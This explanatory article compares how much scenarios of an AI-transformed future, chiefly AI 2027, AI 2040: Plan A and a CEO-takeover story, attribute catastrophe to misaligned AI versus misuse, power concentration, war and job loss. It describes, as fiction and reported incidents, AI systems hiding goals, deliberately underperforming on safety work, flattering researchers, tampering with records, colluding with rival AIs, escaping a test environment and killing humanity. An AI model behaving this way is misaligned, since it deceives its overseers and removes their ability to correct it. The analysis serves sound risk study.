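# How much weight misaligned AI carries in scenarios of an AI-transformed future

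## What a scenario is, and what it means to weigh misaligned AI in it

Scenarios of an AI-transformed future are written accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could change economies, governments and daily life over the coming years or decades. Research groups, governments and individual writers produce them, and they range from a few pages of narrative to long documents with charts and background studies. Many include at least one version that ends badly, but their authors disagree about the cause. In some, AI systems escape human control because they pursue goals that nobody gave them. In others, the systems obey a small group of people, who cause the harm. Still others involve war, mass unemployment, or institutions that slowly stop serving humans.

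Misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, features prominently in this literature. To judge whether it deserves that prominence, a reader has to know whether a given scenario was meant as a prediction or as an exercise, since the two are different kinds of evidence. The reader also has to decide what "weight" means, because people use the word in several ways.

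### Forecasts, exploratory sets and recommendations

The oil company Shell has written scenarios since the early 1970s, largely to make its senior managers think about events that may be only remotely possible. It warns readers that its scenarios are neither predictions nor statements of what should happen. Managers are supposed to check whether a plan would still work in each scenario.

Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) contains three such worlds. In Archipelagos, countries focus on their own security and the world economy grows more slowly. In Surge, AI transforms the economy and the energy system. Shell calls both exploratory because its analysts began with plausible assumptions and worked forward without fixing the result. For the third, Horizon, they fixed the result, a limit of 1.5°C on global warming, and worked out how the world could get there. Shell calls this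 approach "normative", but it does not offer Horizon as advice, and it warns that the steps, though technically possible, may not be plausible.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an exploratory set of five AI futures, ranging from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and disruption stays limited, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For the first edition, developed in 2023, the office picked five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps this approach and adds a sixth factor, the effect of AI on jobs. Nobody ranked the futures by likelihood, which the office considers outside the scope of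 its work. Misaligned systems with hidden goals are central only to Take-Off, but this does not imply a one-in-five chance, because the experts chose the five futures for their variety.

A forecast is a scenario that its authors offer as their best guess, such as *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. Even a best guess may be unlikely to happen as written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland explained that writing a concrete story means filling in many details, each of which the writers consider unlikely. They can therefore consider a broad type of ending far more probable than the particular story that leads to it.

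Forecasts and exploratory sets reflect different attitudes to uncertainty. The Government Office for Science holds that where even the range of outcomes is unknown, calculating probabilities cannot remove the uncertainty, and decision makers do better to prepare for several futures. *AI 2027* argues that concrete public predictions let others check, years later, who was right. A forecast is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of the danger comes from misaligned AI, because its authors have committed to a specific prediction. An exploratory set gives better protection against choosing a policy that works in only one future.

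A recommendation describes a future that its authors want people to bring about. One example is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task) until 2040. If misaligned AI does little harm in a recommendation, that is weak evidence of how dangerous its authors consider misaligned AI, because they may have designed the whole plan around preventing it.

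### Misaligned AI, from flattery to takeover

Developers train modern AI systems on huge numbers of examples and reward the outputs they prefer, rather than writing the systems' behavior line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a system will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the goal that developers reward may be a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a system can learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

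Sycophancy, the tendency of many chatbots to agree with the user rather than answer accurately, is an everyday example of misalignment. Someone asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound, and it praises the plan because agreeable answers earned better ratings in training, though neither the developer nor the user wanted this behavior.

Take-Off describes an extreme case in which, by 2030, AI systems have acquired hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence during training. They have significant control over critical systems and can coordinate with one another in ways that could cause severe harm. If they went on to take decisive power from humans, writers on the subject would call that an AI takeover.

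*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes misalignment from loss of control, a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend stays under their control, but a misaligned system may also stay under their control if the safety measures around it are strong enough. Researchers dispute whether any measures would be strong enough for highly capable systems.

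Humans can also lose control without misaligned AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human oversight. It also mentions "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control even more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, AI could cause humans to lose control in many ways. A scenario in which humans lose control may therefore have little to do with misaligned AI, so anyone counting such scenarios has to check how control was lost in each one.

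### The other drivers

A driver is a cause that changes the outcome of a scenario. Apart from misaligned AI, six drivers recur in the literature.

*Misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. *Concentration of power* means that a few people use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else; the AI systems may do exactly as they are told. *Gradual disempowerment* means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any takeover.

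AI can make war more likely even if no AI system fires a shot. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side keeping some weapons safe from a first strike. If AI made it easier to track missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its arsenal would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis.

*Job loss* is a driver in which AI takes over the work of many people and too few new jobs appear. Economists disagree about how far new jobs will make up for the lost ones. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, left job loss out of the core factors for its AI scenarios because it depends largely on how autonomously AI systems can work. Scenario authors may therefore differ on whether to treat the same development as a driver or a consequence.

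*Race dynamics* are the pressure on companies or states to cut safety in order to stay ahead of rivals. This pressure causes most of its harm through other drivers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

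### Misuse, misalignment and systemic risk

Analysts commonly sort these dangers into three classes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish them by who or what bears the main responsibility. In misuse, it is a human with harmful intent. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which causes harm although the people around it meant well. Systemic risk covers harm that no single actor intended and that arises as AI becomes part of economies and institutions. They include concentration of power, mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human agency in this class. They treat race dynamics as something that makes all the other risks worse. War has no class of its own. Grey and Segerie discuss autonomous weapons under misuse, but a nuclear crisis that AI has made less stable looks more like a systemic risk.

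The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar division, but with "malfunctions" in place of misalignment. This category is broader because it includes ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, as well as loss of control.

Sycophancy fits two of the classes. It is a form of misalignment, because training has produced a system that pursues approval where its makers wanted accuracy. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses it in the chapter on systemic risks, as one way AI can degrade the information people use to make decisions. The same fault harms a person who acts on one flattering answer, and harms public debate when a large part of the public gets its information from chatbots that echo its preferences. Such overlaps are common. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into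 one class. The classes are useful for finding places to intervene, but adding up the harms in each would count some harms twice.

### Why a future dominated by AI need not be a story about misalignment

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding (2022) criticized the quick step from the claim that AI will dominate the future to the view that the best way to prevent bad outcomes is technical safety research aimed at a fast takeoff (a sudden, rapid rise in AI capability). A closely related and tempting inference is that if AI will dominate the future, the main danger must be that AI has the wrong goals.

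Vinding argues that the premise leaves almost everything open. "AI" could refer to machine-learning software, emulations of human brains, or humans who enhance themselves until their intelligence counts as mostly artificial. "Dominated" could describe an AI system with about as much power as an elected government, or one limited only by physics. The change could take decades or centuries. Even if it came quickly, power could be spread across an economy of machines.

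The same openings show that AI could dominate a future without misalignment being the main problem. In the future where humans enhance themselves, AI dominates, but there may be no separate machine whose goals could be wrong. In the future where countless systems hold power and trade and bargain under common laws, those laws may matter as much as any one system's goals.

One could reply that sudden, concentrated change deserves attention even if it is less likely, because more is at stake and whoever shapes the one decisive system shapes everything after it. Vinding doubts both reasons. A set of values could also become permanent in a slow transition, and people may have a better chance of influencing a slow one. To shape the decisive system, people would have to identify it in advance, and they could easily bet on the wrong one. Formal institutions and social values might offer just as much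 leverage, since they affect many agents at once.

This is logically sound, but it gives no reason to think that misalignment is a small problem, and Vinding allows that the opposing position may be reasonable. Vinding's argument also draws support from the judgment that sudden change is unlikely, based partly on trends in computer hardware and economic growth, and that judgment has held up poorly. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of software tasks leading models can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Software is only one domain, and fast progress does not make AI systems misaligned, but it does make it harder to assume that an AI-dominated future would arrive slowly.

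### Three meanings of "weight"

Suppose a barn burns down after a spark lands on dry timber. The fire needed both, since the spark would have died on wet wood and the dry timber could have stood for another fifty years without a spark. Most people would still name the spark as the cause, because it came last.

The weight of misaligned AI can mean how often it is the deciding cause of a bad outcome. This is its *probability share*, the part of a forecaster's total probability of bad outcomes that is assigned to misaligned AI. To give this share, the forecaster must attribute each outcome to a driver, and in a case like the barn that choice is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a company rushes to beat a rival and releases a system whose hidden goals would have been exposed by slower testing. One forecaster will attribute the resulting disaster to misalignment and another to the race, even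 though they agree on everything that happened.

The *counterfactual share* of a driver such as misaligned AI is the part of the bad outcomes that would not happen without it. Using this measure avoids having to divide blame between causes that act together. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) discusses smoking and asbestos, where some cases of disease need both exposures and removing either would prevent them. With AI, it is hard to say what would happen instead. A system with no hidden goals might be exactly what a would-be dictator needs. If so, removing misalignment would change the kind of disaster and prevent less harm than it seems to.

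"Weight" can also mean how much effort misaligned AI deserves from researchers, funders and governments. A person with fixed beliefs can give different numbers for these three meanings, because effort depends on what people can do about a danger, what it would cost, and how many others are already working on it. The owner of the barn may find it cheaper to move the timber than to guard against every spark. Vinding's suggestion that working on institutions and values is promising is about effort, and it could be right even if misaligned AI were the deciding cause of most disasters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly argue that analysts who look only at the last step before a harm will propose policy remedies only for that step, when the chain of causes is often much longer and could be broken elsewhere.

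## AI 2027 and its authors' later work: misaligned AI decides the outcome

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to October 2027, when its leaders and the US government must decide what to do about an AI system that seems to be deceiving them. The story then splits into two endings. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo by 80,000 Hours.

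### From automated coding to Agent-4

OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and it hopes to pull away from them and from China by building AI that automates its research. In early 2026 its engineers use a model called Agent-1 for much of their coding, which makes their progress on algorithms 50% faster. They use the better methods to train Agent-2, which triples their pace in January 2027. This feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI, can lead to very fast progress, known as an intelligence explosion.

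The safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, could probably hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but nobody knows whether it would try. OpenBrain decides not to release it, so only a small circle of staff and officials, and the Chinese spies inside the company, know what it can do. In February 2027 China steals the model.

Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help design Agent-3. Earlier models reasoned in ordinary text, which researchers could read. Agent-3 can also reason using long lists of numbers, which AI researchers call "neuralese". This makes it more capable, but people can no longer follow its reasoning. By the middle of the year OpenBrain's research runs at about ten times the human pace, and most of its human researchers have little left to contribute. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

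Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written list of goals and rules, but it cannot check whether a model has adopted them or only learned to appear to. An earlier model, Agent-1, flattered researchers and, in staged tests, hid evidence that it had failed at a task. Training rewards results that look good, and perfect honesty does not always produce the best-looking ones. Agent-4 ends up caring about success at its tasks and about further AI progress, and it treats the rules as obstacles. One of its tasks is to design its successor, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's rules.

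Researchers become suspicious when they examine Agent-4's internal activity and find signs that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover. They also notice that it does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been holding back on purpose. The evidence is inconclusive, but a whistleblower leaks it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down, with China only a few months behind.

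### The two endings

In the *Race* ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Engineers retrain it until the warning signs disappear, but its goals stay the same. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust and uses the threat from China to argue for ever wider powers. China's leading AI is also misaligned. The two systems negotiate what humans believe is a peace treaty and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to serve both their goals. Factories and solar panels spread. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that humans are in the way, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and wipes out humanity.

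In the *Slowdown* ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, who confirm that Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains new models whose reasoning stays in readable text. To protect its lead during this work, the government puts other American companies' computing power under OpenBrain's control. The new models eventually become superintelligent and do what the committee wants. China's AI is still misaligned but weaker, and the United States promises it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. Great prosperity follows, but an unelected committee now controls the most powerful technology in history. The same team later published a story in which a company's chief executive uses a similar position to take power.

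The two endings are not equally strong predictions, so having one good and one bad ending does not imply even odds. The writers arrived at *Race* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They added *Slowdown* afterwards to also show a more hopeful outcome. In a note to the scenario, the AI Futures Project explains that *Slowdown* was harder to write because it had to reach a good result from a difficult starting point.

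Misaligned AI is the deciding cause of the deaths in *Race*, since a system that shared human goals would not have released the weapons. But the race with China was also a cause, because if China had been years behind, the committee would have had little reason to keep using a system it suspected. A forecaster who counts *Race* entirely toward misaligned AI is therefore choosing to single out one cause among several.

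### Why misalignment is decisive in this story

In *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-1 has faults much like those of real chatbots. The scenario does not assume that AI systems are hostile from the start, but it makes four further assumptions under which such faults lead to a catastrophe.

The first is speed. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses all humans at all tasks. The writers call this roughly their median guess and think the real pace could be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the change would take about five years, giving researchers more time to study each model before it built the next. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people can control AI today partly because they have had time to learn how current systems fail. He expects that knowledge to lose its value when people face a new type of AI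 that another AI invented last week, based on ideas nobody has had time to understand.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing the problem. OpenBrain's best model is always more capable than anything the public has seen, so independent scientists cannot test it, and the few people who can are under pressure to win. China steals Agent-2 and then progresses quickly, leaving the United States with a lead so narrow that even a short delay looks dangerous.

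The most important assumption is that Agent-4 can hide its goals. If an AI misbehaved openly, developers could see each fault, correct it and check the result. But if it knows that developers will retrain it when they discover its real goals, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Neuralese makes its goals easier to hide. In *Slowdown*, the return to readable text is a large part of what saves humanity.

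The team also tests its ideas in war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. It has run about 100, most of which start shortly before companies automate AI research. By the end, according to Kokotajlo, humans have usually handed over so much authority that misaligned AI could easily take over. But the person who plays the AI decides whether it is misaligned, and when that player chooses an aligned AI, the trouble tends to come from the people who control it. The games are therefore evidence about how much damage misaligned AI could do in a race, but not about how likely AI is to be misaligned.

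### Objections from opposite sides

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with today's methods as extremely dangerous, commented that only the *Race* ending is realistic. Its researchers doubt that a company could discover its best model is misaligned and then produce a trustworthy one within months. According to Kokotajlo, they expect people to approve a system that merely seems aligned, long before AI is honest enough to help with the harder problems.

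Kokotajlo disagrees about what is possible with enough time. Developers could change the training, look inside the model, and start again with a design that is easier to understand. After a few years, he thinks, they could have AI at the level of top human experts that is honest in the situations they have tested, though without a guarantee for every future situation. Huge numbers of such systems could then look for a more reliable solution. He is defending slow, well-funded research, and in doing so he concedes much of MIRI's point about *Slowdown*. When the interviewer asked why developers could not fix such problems within a month or two, he answered that even three months would obviously be too short.

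Some critics object that the world could defend itself against any single AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives extraordinary powers to the AI but not to the people defending against it. He argues that if AI can design new biological weapons by 2030, people will also have AI that helps them defend themselves, and killing almost everyone will be far harder than the story suggests. If several companies had AI of similar strength, each system could also expose or resist the others.

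*AI 2027* contains one reply, since its American and Chinese AIs are rivals but still make a deal at humanity's expense. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives a longer one. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, and the US government orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 finds strong signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts cannot be sure which to believe. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has allied with China's leading AI.

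Competition helps somewhat in that version. A second company provides an independent check, and the government can switch off the dangerous model because it has another to fall back on. The story makes it plausible that AI systems could conspire, but it doesn't show that they probably would. How much competition helps depends largely on whether the competing systems fail in the same way. If every company uses similar training methods under similar pressure, their systems may share hidden faults, and adding more of them would help little. If some are trustworthy and nearly as capable as the best, Buterin's objection is strong, and the extinction in *Race* becomes much less likely.

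### How the predictions have held up

In July 2026 Kokotajlo judged that events were going roughly as he had expected. In 2025 the team had predicted, controversially, that the length of coding tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. He says this appears to be happening, although METR's test had become too easy to measure the best models precisely. He also says that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo is assessing his own work, but the blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also calls the predictions remarkably accurate so far.

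Some of the wrong predictions bear on the argument about misaligned AI. During a hacking test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Kokotajlo had not expected anything that serious by 2026. On the other hand, he had expected the leading AI company to gain more influence over the US government than it has, and he finds the Trump administration more willing to restrain AI companies than he predicted. AI 2027 also gave OpenBrain a clear lead over its American rivals, but at the start of 2026, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged, several companies were competing for first place.

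The scenario's good record so far provides little evidence about its endings. Through 2026 it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and its writers describe the later part as much less certain. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they name April 2027 as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Agent-4 appears five months after that. The record supports the team's view of how fast AI would improve, which is one of the four assumptions, but it does not yet test whether a highly capable AI would hide a long-term goal and act on it.

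The team's median forecast for superhuman AI was never 2027. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but they gave later years a higher combined probability. If these events came in 2030 instead, the scenario could still be right about the dangers.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Critics complained that *AI 2027* described a disaster without explaining how to avoid it. The team responded with its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. The story starts in the present. AI dominates the 2028 US election, and in 2029 the new president has five options.

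| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D, "default" | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can and gives AI growing military and economic responsibility, in order to beat China |
| C, "burn the lead" | Adds safety rules, but only as many as it can afford without losing its lead, which means a delay of a few months |
| B | Does the same as in Plan C, and also sabotages or otherwise weakens China's AI projects |
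| S, "shut it all down" | Reaches an international agreement to stop creating new AI systems, while existing ones may continue to run |
| A | Agrees with China to continue AI development slowly, in public view and under mutual inspection |

In the team's short stories for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. Kokotajlo sympathizes with Plan S but fears that a complete stop would not last. A later government might abandon it, and research would then resume at full speed with few of the safety problems solved.

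Plan A has four principles. Governments ban intelligence explosions, so AI improves at about the pace of recent decades. Companies publish how they train their models, while conversations with customers remain private. AI spreads to many companies and countries, which prevents a monopoly. Finally, progress must be reversible, meaning that if the agreement collapses, countries can destroy the computing power built under it. To make this possible, the United States might build its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China builds its own in Canada.

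Despite the slowdown, AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession in the mid-2030s, and governments hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and every citizen receives a payment in place of wages. Governments limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. They allow superintelligence only once researchers have found a reliable way to align it, and could have delayed it further if that work had failed.

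### Five problems in order of concern

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo ranked the five problems that worry him most about building superintelligence. The ranking is better evidence of the weight of misaligned AI than the scenarios are, because he compares the problems directly.

He worries least about misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states, because defenders will usually have more money and better AI than the attackers. Biological weapons may be an exception, since a single successful attack could be very hard to stop.

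Kokotajlo's next concern is job loss, because he expects superintelligence to threaten nearly all jobs. People would lose their income, and governments would have less reason to care about citizens they no longer needed as workers or soldiers.

The third problem is world war. If one country is about to gain superintelligence, others may fear that they will soon lose their economies and that their nuclear weapons will no longer protect them. They might attack while they still can.

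He puts concentration of power second. One to three companies could take over most of the world's work and decide in private what values their AI systems have. A small political bias in a chatbot used by millions could influence an election without anyone noticing. Later, whoever commanded a robot army could carry out a coup without the consent of human soldiers.

Loss of control to misaligned AI worries him most. In his account, AI systems end up with goals that differ from the intended ones, and humans have given these systems too much control to take it back. He considers this outcome more likely than not if the current race continues. He believes alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he does not expect people to solve it soon enough.

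Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15%, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The authors' estimates of the chance that governments will adopt such a plan range from 5% to 20%. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that an unlikely plan is still useful as a minimum standard, because voters can ask whether a politician's AI policy would lead to an outcome as good as Plan A's.

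Readers cannot derive a probability share for misaligned AI from these numbers, because Kokotajlo put no figures on the other four problems and the 15% covers every kind of total catastrophe. His list is in order of concern, which reflects how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The problems also cause one another. For example, a government that fears a world war has a reason to hand its weapons to an AI it does not understand. Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not, yet he still ranks concentration of power as a major danger. He says that people who do not believe in loss of control should support Plan A because of concentration of power alone.

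The war games support the same conclusion. About ten began by assuming that the United States and China want a deal like Plan A, and on average these went much better than the others. Roughly two of them still ended in AI takeover after a new American government lifted the restrictions. In another, the US president used aligned AI systems to become a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

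### Dry tinder and selective optimism

Tom Davidson accepts the case for slowing down but worries about what happens if the deal fails. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. The structures stand for computing power, which keeps growing under Plan A because countries stop improving AI software around 2030 but continue building data centers. By Davidson's count, they have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 and about 10,000 times as much in 2040.

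The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With a hundredfold increase by 2033, an explosion that year would be about 25 times faster. With a 10,000-fold increase by 2040, it would be about 600 times faster. Changes that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. A country that secretly broke the agreement might have superintelligence before anyone could react, and the fear that a rival will break it gives countries a reason to break it first.

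Under the plan, countries deter cheating by threatening to destroy each other's data centers. Davidson doubts that leaders would carry out the threat, because their country would lose its own data centers in return, and by then much of its economy would depend on them. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheater. Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be huge and thinks it should be, so that countries carry out the threat only to prevent something even worse. He admits that if the danger looked moderate, they might let the cheater go ahead.

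Davidson would rather stop the construction of data centers and let software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, countries would need years to build the missing computers. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that the safest designs may need ten times as much computing power as the most efficient ones. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer. He would let software improve first because adding computers later is easier than persuading countries to destroy them.

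How much this matters depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion would kill everyone with 99% probability anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk is 10%, and there might otherwise have been no explosion, the stockpile of computers could make things much worse. So two people can agree on every detail of Plan A but disagree about whether to try it, because they give misaligned AI different weight. Davidson also fears that the plan would help China catch up and could end in a global dictatorship, but he believes the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese domination.

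Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticize drafts of the scenario, made broader objections in an essay called *Selective optimism*. He calls Plan A an optimistic forecast in which readers cannot easily tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. For example, the handover of control to AI happens in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a mature science in the story. Ngo would want a far slower handover. Zvi reports that the authors would too, and they have published a supplement that separates their hopes from their predictions. Kokotajlo concedes that they could have made the difference clearer.

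Ngo also questions the assumption that the United States and China will race. He argues that AI will disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence, and that leaders who fear for their own position may become cautious even without a treaty. Treating the race as inevitable could help cause it. Kokotajlo has moved some way toward this view. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, though he still expects a dangerous race if governments do nothing.

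Their deepest disagreement is about speed. In July 2026 Ngo argued that AI had changed the world much less than people would have expected from its test scores, and that the authors had not explained why this gap should close. He expects AI companies to gain power gradually, until control over AI matters about as much in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military does now. Kokotajlo replied that revenue had grown faster than he predicted, and that AI companies' use of AI to speed up their research is itself a real-world effect, probably the most important one. His reply is strongest for the intelligence explosion that his scenarios depend on, which could begin inside a few companies while the rest of the economy had hardly changed. But AI would meet the delays Ngo has in mind once it had to run factories and armies, and people would then have more time to discover that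 something was wrong with it.

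## Aligned AI in the hands of a few people

*AI 2027* ends in extinction because Agent-4 has goals of its own. Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, keeps the same company, models and dates but has alignment succeed. OpenBrain's AI has the goals its trainers intend. The chief executive has secretly chosen those goals, and nobody else can tell whom the AI serves. Humanity survives, but he ends up in control of most of its future.

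In Kastner's version of the story, the AI has the intended goals, but the danger comes from a person instead. If giving the AI those goals had been enough to produce a good outcome, misalignment would account for nearly all the danger in the original story.

### A chief executive with a loyal AI

By July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive expects superintelligence soon and fears the government will push him aside once it notices. He believes he is serving humanity, and he also likes being in control. In August he has the company's AI trained to be secretly loyal to him. Agent-4 appears to follow OpenBrain's written rules, and it passes its hidden loyalty on to Agent-5. The president sets up an oversight committee later that year, but by then it is too late to make a difference.

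The executive takes power without a military coup. Agent-5 advises every ambitious person in the country, but it gives him and his allies better advice and tilts social media slightly in his favor. One of his allies wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser. Eventually the president is a figurehead, like a Japanese emperor under a shogun, and Chinese diplomats settle matters with the executive before they meet the president. People enjoy peace, prosperity and new medicines. Kastner warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could be far worse, with a police state or even genocide.

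The story rests on four assumptions:

- Developers solve alignment in time, so the leading models have the goals their developers intend.
- Checking a model's goals is harder than instilling them, so nobody discovers the plot.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead. Rivals of similar strength would make it harder for a single group to act against the government and civil society.
- The chief executive of the leading company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity.

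Kastner acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, because if people cannot tell what goals an AI has, it is unclear how they could make sure it has the right ones. The tension is weaker if good tests exist but the company fails to run them, a possibility Kastner also allows. The AI Futures Project thinks the first assumption may well be false. The third assumption did not match the state of the industry at the start of 2026.

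Kastner leaves readers to judge the fourth, but people in the industry have worried about it for years. Emails made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman show that OpenAI's founders discussed the danger of an AI dictatorship. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would be a bad idea to create a structure that would let one person become a dictator if he chose to.

Individual members of the AI Futures Project gave guesses from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself does not take over. The overall chance is lower because AI might take over, especially for someone who considers that likely. The guesses are not conditional on Kastner's other assumptions, so they should already allow for the possibility that no chief executive would try. They cover only a chief executive who rules alone. The team gives a higher figure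 when it includes small groups, such as a faction of the committee that governs at the end of *Slowdown*. A head of state could also seize power in the same way.

### Doubts about persuasion

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, questioned the political part of the story. One critic guessed that slightly biased media and small acts of sabotage would raise the executive's odds of becoming the world's de facto dictator at most tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The critic doubted that TikTok could have put a strongly pro-Beijing candidate in power, because people who are losing power tend to notice that something is wrong. Another reader pointed out that research on persuasion shows how to nudge large groups, but not how to make a particular official take a particular step.

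Kastner replied that the executive starts with power and prestige, and that Agent-5 would know what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. Another defender argued that Agent-5 would not need to be far better at politics than the best humans, because millions of copies would work together. When someone pointed out that *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as far better than any human at politics, the critic conceded that the manipulation would then probably succeed. No human politician provides a useful precedent for such skill, and the two sides still disagree about how soon AI could reach it and how much it could achieve against so many people who want power for themselves.

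### Why rulers have needed other people

A would-be dictator has less need to persuade people if he doesn't need their help. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers. These people can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have often declined to take part in coups, and in 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

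AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. A leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey only him. This might happen even if he didn't plan it. In one of the report's examples, a head of state demands during a crisis that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both his orders and the law, but don't specify which takes priority. When the two conflict, some robots follow an illegal order.

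AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person, as in Kastner's story. Once AI builds its own successors, a single generation with a secret loyalty inside a company could pass it on to later generations until it reached the systems that control weapons. A third danger is that a few people could have much more capable AI than anyone else. Tom Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company leader who diverted 1% of the firm's computing power could have the equivalent of a million highly capable people planning a seizure of power. Kokotajlo made the underlying point when he told Rodriguez in an interview that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans".

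More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, mostly outside mature democracies. Davidson thinks established democracies could become more vulnerable once AI runs much of their armed forces. Elected leaders can also dismantle a democracy from within. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office and removed most of the checks on his power.

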